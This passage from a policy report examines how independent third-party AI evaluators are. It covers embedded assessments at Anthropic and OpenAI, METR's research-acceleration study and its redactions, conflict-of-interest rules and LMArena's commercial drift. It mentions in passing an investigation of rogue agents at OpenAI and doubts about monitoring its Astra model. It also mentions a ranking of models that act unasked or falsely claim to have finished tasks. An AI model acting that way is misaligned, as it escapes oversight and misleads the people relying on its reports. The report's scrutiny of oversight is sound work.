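- Evaluators are open about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms of the work.

More than 200 people have now signed the letter, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and some signatories lead organizations in this field, so they are asking for work they might do themselves. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, and the ban on other significant business is strict enough that Accenture would have trouble meeting it at Anthropic.

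Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedding evaluators in AI companies borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and federal rules require plants to admit them. Embedded AI evaluators do not yet have that government backing. They work for private organizations, usually under contracts that the AI companies chose to sign.

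#### Anthropic and OpenAI open their offices

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team gets company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

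OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's four-month pilot covers training, evaluation and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and Apollo has promised to report publicly on the limits of its access.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot. But he argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12, and he hopes it will lead to that. A four-month pilot also falls short of the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends, though it is a big improvement on three days.

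### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's most detailed embedded project so far tested these terms on a sensitive subject. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and by how much. If AI systems help build their successors faster, there is less time to notice and fix problems.

METR's study of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark results, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw employee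 surveys but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is right. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

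| Basis of the estimate | Current speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The estimate when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |

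METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model entirely on its own.

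#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR disclosed this at the top of the report. It could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed in a table the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

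This is a good example of how to disclose redactions, because readers know what kind of evidence is missing, who removed it and why. They still can't check the conclusion, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because its competitors would want details about how to do AI research faster. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything from a report on research speed. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for people to rely on opaque judgments. Outsiders can trust a financial auditor's short verdict partly because accountants agree on how to reach one, whereas AI evaluators have no such agreed method.

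As a partial remedy, a government institute could read the full assessment and publish a short opinion on whether the redactions were fair and whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. METR has already done something similar for Anthropic's own risk reports, and it published its review of the August 2026 report alongside this assessment.

#### Changes during the project

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny's account gives no reason for this. There may have been an innocent one, but a company with this power could also use it to avoid awkward questions. A contract should fix the scope at the start and let the evaluator publish any later change, as METR did here.

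METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Even generous access depends on employees being willing to answer questions. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees around the start of October 2026 raised doubts about whether employees could do so safely.

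OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR during the rogue-agent investigation; Mikita Balesni, who worked on OpenAI's side of the same investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. In a letter published on October 8, the three denied any foul play in their communication with METR and denied leaking concerns to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end METR's work or give outside auditors much less access (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

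Each gave a different account of the reason for their dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and IT staff never completed her request to remove it.
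- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation. It has not published the specific violations.

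Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. A company is entitled to fire people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But if Korbak's account is accurate, someone lost their job over how they spoke to an evaluator the company had invited in. Whichever side is right, other employees may become more guarded with evaluators.

OpenAI did not end METR's work, and in November it named METR as one of its four assessors. That is mildly reassuring about the company's intentions, but it doesn't show how freely its staff now talk.

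An evaluator can protect itself a little through its contract with the developer. The contract could name several contacts, set written rules for what employees may share, and forbid the developer from punishing anyone who follows those rules. It could also let evaluators interview staff without a manager in the room.

### A legal form with access built in

US procurement rules already give federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) both privileged access and a duty of independence. An FFRDC meets a long-term research need that a government agency's own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well. RAND and the Aerospace Corporation both run FFRDCs.

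Under section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a federally funded research and development center gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, be free from organizational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. The agreement with the sponsor lasts up to five years, and the agency must review the need for the center before renewing the agreement. The government began overhauling the regulation in 2025, so anyone drafting an agreement should work from the current wording.

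The ban on competition addresses the problem that Space Technology Laboratories had with missile contractors. It doesn't require a spin-out, because a center may be a distinct unit of a larger parent.

An FFRDC for AI evaluation would still need to secure access to developers. The rule on FFRDCs covers the data of the government and its suppliers, but government interest alone doesn't give the center access to a private company's files. An agency that buys AI models could make access for the center a condition of its contracts with developers, or Congress could require access by law. Either way, the center would be independent of developers but dependent on its government sponsor, which might be a problem if the government wanted reassuring results.

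### What laws and pledges require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it, but a developer could lawfully report that none were involved.

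California's SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the documents the law requires, but the developer must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The rule covers the developer's own documents, not an evaluator's report, but an evaluator could include the same rule in its contract. A developer that already follows the rule under SB 53 would find it hard to argue that it is unworkable in a contract.

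The law also bars developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Private evaluators aren't among those recipients, so an employee in Korbak's position would have clearer protection for going to the attorney general than for telling METR anything. This part of the law probably doesn't protect embedded evaluators, because they aren't the developer's employees.

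New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach and, like California's law, doesn't give outside evaluators a right of access. Its deadline for reporting safety incidents is 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding of these texts. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that have searched and found nobody suitable. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing models and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone.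 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged, according to Anthropic, to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the agreements break Altman's stronger promise. The pledge doesn't entitle any particular evaluator to models, documents or workspace, so a new spin-out should assume that its contract is its only protection.

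## Rules on shareholdings, job moves and personal ties

A contract can define what a developer owes an evaluator, but it can't remove the ties that the evaluator's staff have through past jobs or marriage. These ties are the hardest to remove because the labor market is so small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a field with a few specialized private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. Developers' safety teams and funders' AI programs want people with the same skills, and probably only a few hundred people have those skills.

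People therefore move often between organizations. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at a Georgetown University research center, and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Personal ties are harder for an evaluator to rule out than donations, because it can't order its staff to end friendships. If it hired only people without friends at AI companies, few of its staff would know how developers build these models.

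### What evaluators ask of their own staff

METR staff write down the full details of any potential conflict, including what the person involved did on the assessment. They then apply METR's "reasonable person" test by asking whether an outsider who knew all this would trust the assessment materially less.

This test is stricter than a similar one used by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sets independence rules for the auditors of listed companies. An auditor fails the SEC's test only if a reasonable investor who knew the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't be objective. An outsider could easily trust a METR report less without reaching that conclusion.

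The weakness of METR's test is that its own staff have to guess how outsiders would react. People who have spent years in a close-knit field may find its friendships less suspicious than a stranger would. METR could show the written details to a few outsiders and ask how they would react.

Transluce has firmer rules. Staff, board members and contractors who carry out or oversee an evaluation must report potential conflicts. At a minimum, Transluce recuses anyone who works for the developer under test or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, an unmarried partner or a dependent. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers.

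The policy doesn't define "significant", so it's unclear whether $5,000 of shares would count. The minimum rule also leaves out past jobs, job offers, siblings and friends. Someone with one of these ties might have to report it, but Transluce would then decide what to do.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. It also refuses pay that depends on the results, and any grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The published norms don't mention relatives or job moves, but they describe only part of Apollo's internal policy.

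Recusal also can't easily deal with shares in Apollo itself. If its staff own some, they will all benefit when developers buy its monitoring product.

A developer may check for conflicts too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening could catch real conflicts, such as an evaluator who also advises a rival, but it could also give OpenAI a pretext for turning away a critic. Transluce should therefore publish how many people OpenAI rejects and why.

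### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, comes with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including METR and Transluce, so these organizations were writing rules for themselves. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

Three of the requirements deal with conflicts:

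- **Control (2.2):** the developer of the system under test must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy (2.3):** the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- **Disclosure (2.4):** the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. These include equity stakes, and any evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

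AEF-1 bars control by the developer but mostly handles other ties through disclosure, so readers can decide how much to discount a finding. This works well if the disclosure is specific, but few readers can tell how much a particular friendship or shareholding matters.

### The rules for financial auditors

US auditors work under much more specific rules. Some come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and others from the SEC and professional standards. These are the main ones for auditors of listed companies:

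| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Someone on the audit team, or their spouse, partner or dependent, owns shares in the client | Not allowed, however small the holding |
| A team member's parent, sibling or adult child owns shares in the client | Allowed up to 5% of the company, if the relative doesn't control it |
| A close relative has an accounting or financial oversight job at the client | The team member can't work on the audit |
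| Someone leaves the client to join the audit firm | They can't work on an audit of any period when they were at the client |
| A team member discusses a job with the client | They must tell the firm and leave the team at once |
| A team member takes a financial oversight job at the client | The firm can't audit the client until a cooling-off period has passed |
| The lead partner and the reviewing partner | They must leave the audit after five years, for five years |
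| Other partners with a major role in the audit | They must leave after seven years, for two years |

Under the cooling-off rule, an audit firm loses a client if one of that client's auditors joins it too soon. The auditor is free to take the job, although people often describe the rule as a one-year ban on auditors joining their clients. The rule covers only jobs with oversight of the company's financial reporting, such as chief financial officer or board member. The one-year period runs back from the start of an annual audit, so the required gap between the two jobs can be nearly two years.

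The ban on owning shares covers the audit team, managers who can influence the audit, and every partner in the lead partner's office. An evaluator with a single office would therefore have to apply it to all its senior people.

Five years is probably too long for an evaluator to stay embedded with one developer. Someone who sits beside a developer's engineers every day could become close to them in months. An evaluation organization could limit each placement to a year and send a different lead next time, if it has one.

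### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 leaves obvious conflicts uncovered, and some of the gaps he found are important. He also contrasts its roughly 19 pages with the medical journal editors' conflict policy, which is about one page, though the difference in length matters little. He complains that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI and that about a third cite the forum's own members, even though other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades.

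#### Past and future jobs

The checklist covers people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. It has no question about someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting contract or has a job offer. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, whose authors must declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

One evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic while working on METR's assessment of the company. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, and it disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, which the checklist didn't require. An audit firm would have taken the evaluator off the project as soon as the talks began.

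The second is Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR in about September 2025. METR credited him for work on evaluations and infrastructure in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to Bak-Coleman, Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. The checklist covers only current jobs, so leaving this one out didn't break any rule.

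The auditor rules might also have allowed Cunningham's work, because he had left OpenAI before the period under assessment, though he would have needed to sell any OpenAI shares first. But an AI model or a safety procedure can take a long time to develop, so an evaluator may judge something that former colleagues built while they worked together. The report could have addressed this with a sentence mentioning his old job.

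The third is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people too well. OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. Hewitt later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. That report was about mental health, not persuasion, so he wasn't simply evaluating his own work. But OpenAI published the GPT-4o document in August 2024, so under the *PNAS* rule he would still have to declare the consulting in 2026.

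#### A competitor's stake

AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. So OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that tests Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake OpenAI held, but it could still meet the requirement on control.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's announcement lists Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue the assessment.

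Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. One investor in a large funding round often has very little control. The risk here is also that a report will be too harsh on OpenAI, which could benefit Anthropic, rather than too lenient, which is the usual concern.

The auditor rules cover ties between an auditor and its client at length but don't specifically ban a small investment by the client's rival. Bak-Coleman found a better model in American cardiology. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

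The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further than AEF-1, saying in its September 2026 letter that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. This seems to include rivals of the company being tested. It's unclear whether a minority investment counts as ownership. Goodfire could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the size of Anthropic's stake and any rights that come with it.

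#### Family, friends and colleagues

AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a staff member's spouse, partner or dependent. Bak-Coleman objects that this leaves out other relatives, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical example, two siblings start an AI company together. The brother then gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organization that tests her company, and nothing on the checklist would reveal the tie.

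The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should still apply to the brother, but a checklist is supposed to remind people of what they might forget or prefer not to mention. The auditor rules would bar him from the work if his sister controlled the company or owned more than 5% of it, but might not if she had an ordinary job there and a few shares. The SEC has no specific rule on friends either, so a close friendship would come under its general test.

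Bak-Coleman's other two objections concern an evaluator's hope of future access and its donors' shares in developers. An evaluator can't remove either tie by changing its staff rules.

### The objections to METR's staff

In September 2026, developers promised to let outside evaluators into their offices, and critics began examining who those evaluators were. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the top AI companies.

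Curi described two cases at METR. In the first, one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's rogue agents is married to Paul Christiano, who founded METR's former parent and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In the second, an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. The point about funding doesn't address the marriage, but the one about timing is much better, because a later board seat couldn't have affected the findings unless the couple already expected it. METR could strengthen its answer about timing by publishing the date when OpenAI and Christiano first discussed the seat.

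Under the auditor rules, the marriage would matter more for future work. A spouse's board seat counts as a financial oversight role, so the investigator would have to stay off OpenAI projects while Christiano was on the board. The new hire from Anthropic could join METR, but couldn't assess anything Anthropic did while it employed them.

Gyges thinks METR's problem goes beyond individual staff. He argues that METR would probably have to decline to evaluate Anthropic at all if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants. He points to Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work and used to list him as an adviser. Several prominent METR employees also previously held senior jobs at Coefficient.

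Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict. That's probably right as a matter of professional judgment, but the SEC's specific rules cover spouses, partners and close relatives, not former housemates. An old friendship with an adviser wouldn't automatically disqualify the whole organization. Gyges's question about METR's managers has a stronger basis, because audit firms must check the people who supervise an audit as well as those who carry it out.

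### Whether the work needs former insiders

In response to these objections, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. There's a lot of truth in this. Someone who has helped train a large model has a much better idea of where a developer might overlook or hide a problem.

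Auditors need inside knowledge too, and many of them later work for companies they used to audit. But accounting is a huge profession with agreed methods, so a large firm that has to take someone off an audit can usually find a qualified replacement within days. METR might have only one person who understands a particular monitoring system.

The SEC exempts audit firms with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners from rotating their partners, as long as the US audit regulator reviews the audits concerned at least every three years. Similarly, a small evaluator that can't replace a person with a conflict of interest could pay an outside expert to check that person's work and publish the result.

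Medical journals find it harder to avoid conflicts of interest, because the leading experts on a drug have often worked with its manufacturer. The journals mostly let these experts publish but require them to disclose the ties. In 2002, the *New England Journal of Medicine* loosened its ban on financial ties for people writing editorials and review articles, because its editors were struggling to find experts who had none. It began to accept ties worth up to $10,000 a year.

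The shortage of experts therefore justifies hiring former insiders to evaluate models, but not letting them keep their shares, since they would be just as expert after selling them. Some former employees of private companies can't sell when they like, but the evaluation organization can keep them off work on their old employer until they do. The shortage also doesn't explain why a report would leave out someone's recent job.

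### Four invented cases

In all these cases, an evaluator tests models for Developer X. In the adapted auditor rules, a job with responsibility for the model's safety or for the claims being tested replaces a financial oversight job.

| Case | Under AEF-1 | Under the adapted auditor rules |
|---|---|---|
| Maya is testing X's new model. X offers her a job, and she declines it two weeks later. | She can stay. | She must leave the project when the talks begin. |
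| Elena's husband owns $20,000 of X's shares. | She can stay if the evaluator discloses the shares. | She must leave the project, or he must sell. |
| Samir's brother works in X's sales team and owns $50,000 of its shares. | He can stay. | He can stay. |
| Ruth leads an evaluation of X. Two months after publication, she becomes X's head of safety. | Nothing happens to the finished evaluation. | The evaluator can't assess X again until the cooling-off period ends. |

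Maya's "no" doesn't fully solve the problem, because for two weeks she had a reason to please X. The checklist has no question about job offers, so the evaluator would have to remember its general duty to disclose. Removing her is safer if someone else can finish the tests. Otherwise, the evaluator could have a colleague review her work, as METR did.

The size of Elena's holding makes no difference under the auditor rules, but Transluce would have to decide whether $20,000 was significant. A flat ban is simpler for everyone and avoids the need to discuss Elena's wealth.

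Samir's brother owns a tiny fraction of X and doesn't work on anything Samir is testing. If the brother moved to the team that tests X's safeguards, the adapted auditor rules would require Samir to leave the project, but AEF-1's checklist would still have no question about the brother. The evaluator should tell readers about him in either case.

The auditor rules fit AI worst in Ruth's case. A developer could get rid of a critical evaluator for a year or more by hiring its lead. A listed company would gain little from doing this, because the law requires it to have an auditor and it would have to find another. AI developers usually have no legal duty to have an evaluator.

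Making Ruth wait would be better than punishing the evaluator. She could promise not to join any developer within a year of evaluating it, but California, where METR is based, generally won't enforce such a promise. X could instead promise in its access contract not to hire her during that year, though a lawyer would need to check that this complied with competition law. If neither promise would be enforceable, the evaluator should announce her move and ask an outsider to recheck the report.

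## How separated evaluators become dependent again

An evaluator can leave its parent with good contracts and strict staff rules and still depend on developers a few years later. It might come to rely on their fees, turn its testing into a business with shareholders, or sell itself to a developer or a developer's supplier. Its staff might also leave and sell developers the skills they learned at the evaluator.

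### Commercial growth: LMArena

A free public leaderboard costs money to run and earns nothing, and the companies most willing to pay for the data behind it are often the ones it ranks. Once their fees cover the payroll, the evaluator has a reason to keep rules those companies like, even if none of them asks for a favor. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's acquired the same incentive when they began charging the companies whose debt they rated.

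LMArena launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at Berkeley. In each "battle," a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their battles, not counting ties.

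#### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected a sample of live battles to identify unreleased models that developers were testing under code names. They disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

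"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 in early 2025. It found no such tests by academic labs. A developer could test many versions privately and publish only the best score.

If a developer submits several copies of the same model, their highest score will on average be above the model's true score through luck alone, because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes and contains some random error. The gap grows with the number of copies.

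Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena (formerly LMArena) replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That's true, but a developer that can discard scores can keep only the luckiest one. With margins of about 20 points either way, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

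LMArena's response was stronger on the size of the effect. It pointed out that the bonus from luck shrinks as new votes arrive after release, and estimated the bonus at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected that a simulation in the paper, which gave a gain of about 100 points, relied on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. The April 2025 version of the paper is inconsistent about this gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulation is good evidence of the direction of the bias but not of its size.

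LMArena also said that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is fair if the public gets the same model. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 entry turned out to be a version customized to appeal to voters. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. It also added the public version to the site and tightened its rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

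The two sides also argued about data. Developers can see and train on the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) had together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9%. The paper's two figures add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagreed about how to label the models.

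To see whether the data helps, the researchers trained models with different amounts of it. When 70% of the training mix came from the Arena, a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI rather than by human voters. Rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on the site, but a model trained to do well on one might improve less on the other. The data probably helps a developer's ranking, but no outsider has measured by how much.

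LMArena denied favoring anyone. It said any provider could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that providers could test multiple versions. That suggests the old policy hadn't made this clear, and smaller labs may not have known they could do it.

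Nearly all of this happened before LMArena became a company, when it was a university project that already depended on developers for models and attention. Venture capital didn't create the problem, but it gave LMArena more to lose by fixing it.

#### LMArena as a company

When LMArena announced its company in April 2025, it promised that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". In September, it began selling AI Evaluations, a service for developers and other businesses, and said it would still evaluate all public models by the same method. The research firm Sacra reports that customers pay based on the number of battles, votes and prompts they use.

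*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue grew from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June. In October, the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). That valuation is about 31 times its annualized revenue in June, so its investors must expect a lot more growth.

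Popularity with the public doesn't guarantee such growth. Yupp, a rival with more than 1.3 million users and some AI labs as paying customers, shut down in March 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese-language news report *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

In a March 2026 podcast, TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. It clearly is one, though the site's design limits the harm. Visitors vote without knowing which models they are comparing, and a developer can't stop a public model's test once it has begun. Nobody has shown that paying Arena raises a model's score.

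The money is more likely to affect the rules, and some of these have changed since LMArena became a company:

- **Open data:** LMArena (2025) promised in May to share 100% of the votes behind the leaderboard from July of that year. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised only "a fraction of the data".
- **Warning labels:** In 2025, a score counted as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label now covers any model tested anonymously before release, but lasts only until "enough" new votes have arrived.
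- **Retired models:** Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though LMArena had officially listed only 47 as retired. In May 2025, months before it sold any evaluations, LMArena promised a public list of retired models, which Arena now keeps.

Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither. It guarantees that at least 20% of battles will involve only public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Because customers pay by volume, a strict limit on private tests would probably cost Arena money. But Arena had no limit as a university project either, so money may not be the reason it has none now.

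Arena is now moving into safety. In October 2026 it called for a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and said it was starting to take on that role. Its new alignment ranking measures whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A developer could use a high rank to reassure a government, so selective testing would do more damage here than on a chatbot ranking.

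An outsider can spot this kind of dependence early by comparing old and new versions of an evaluator's policies. It's a bad sign if a precise promise becomes vague, or if the evaluator stops publishing data that others need to check its results. It's also a bad sign if the evaluator takes money from companies it ranks without disclosing how much each one pays.

### Conversion into a business: Underwriters Laboratories

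A nonprofit tester can also turn its testing into a for-profit company and sell shares in it. The testers then have to satisfy shareholders who want profits, while their customers want to pass the tests.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products for safety, became dependent in this way over more than a century. Its present testing company, UL Solutions, traces its history to the nonprofit Underwriters Electrical Bureau in 1894. Fire insurers paid for the early work, and they had good reason to want accurate results because they lost money when faulty wiring burned down a building. Over time, manufacturers became the main customers.

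UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012 and left its research and standards work in the nonprofit part. UL Research Institutes now does the research, UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and UL Solutions sells testing and certification.

UL Standards & Engagement was UL Solutions' only shareholder until April 2024, when UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange. In the listing, UL Standards & Engagement sold 19.4% of its holding and said it would spend the proceeds on its charitable work and on research at UL Research Institutes. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2024), which advised on the sales, valued the listing at $1.08 billion and a second sale that September at $980 million, and UL Solutions received no money from either.

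Manufacturers' fees eventually pay for safety research that the manufacturers don't control, which is an advantage over ordinary commercial funding. But the nonprofit that writes standards also owns most of UL Solutions, which earns more when standards require more testing. UL Solutions also sells software and advice, so it could end up testing a product it had advised on.

The nonprofit still has almost total control of UL Solutions through shares with extra votes. But the finance news service IFR reported that these extra votes end after seven years, or sooner if the nonprofit's stake falls below 35%. Its stake was about 70% after the second sale. From 2031 at the latest, it will need enough ordinary votes to keep control.

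These changes don't show that UL's tests have become less reliable. UL also has customers in many industries and can afford to lose one, while an AI evaluator may have only five or six possible customers at the frontier.

When an evaluator is a listed company, the warning signs of renewed dependence are easy to find in its filings. They include a nonprofit owner that keeps selling shares, control rights with an end date, and growing income from advising the companies it tests. A private company can keep most of this information to itself, so an AI evaluator with outside investors should publish it voluntarily.

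### Acquisition: Promptfoo and Hugging Face

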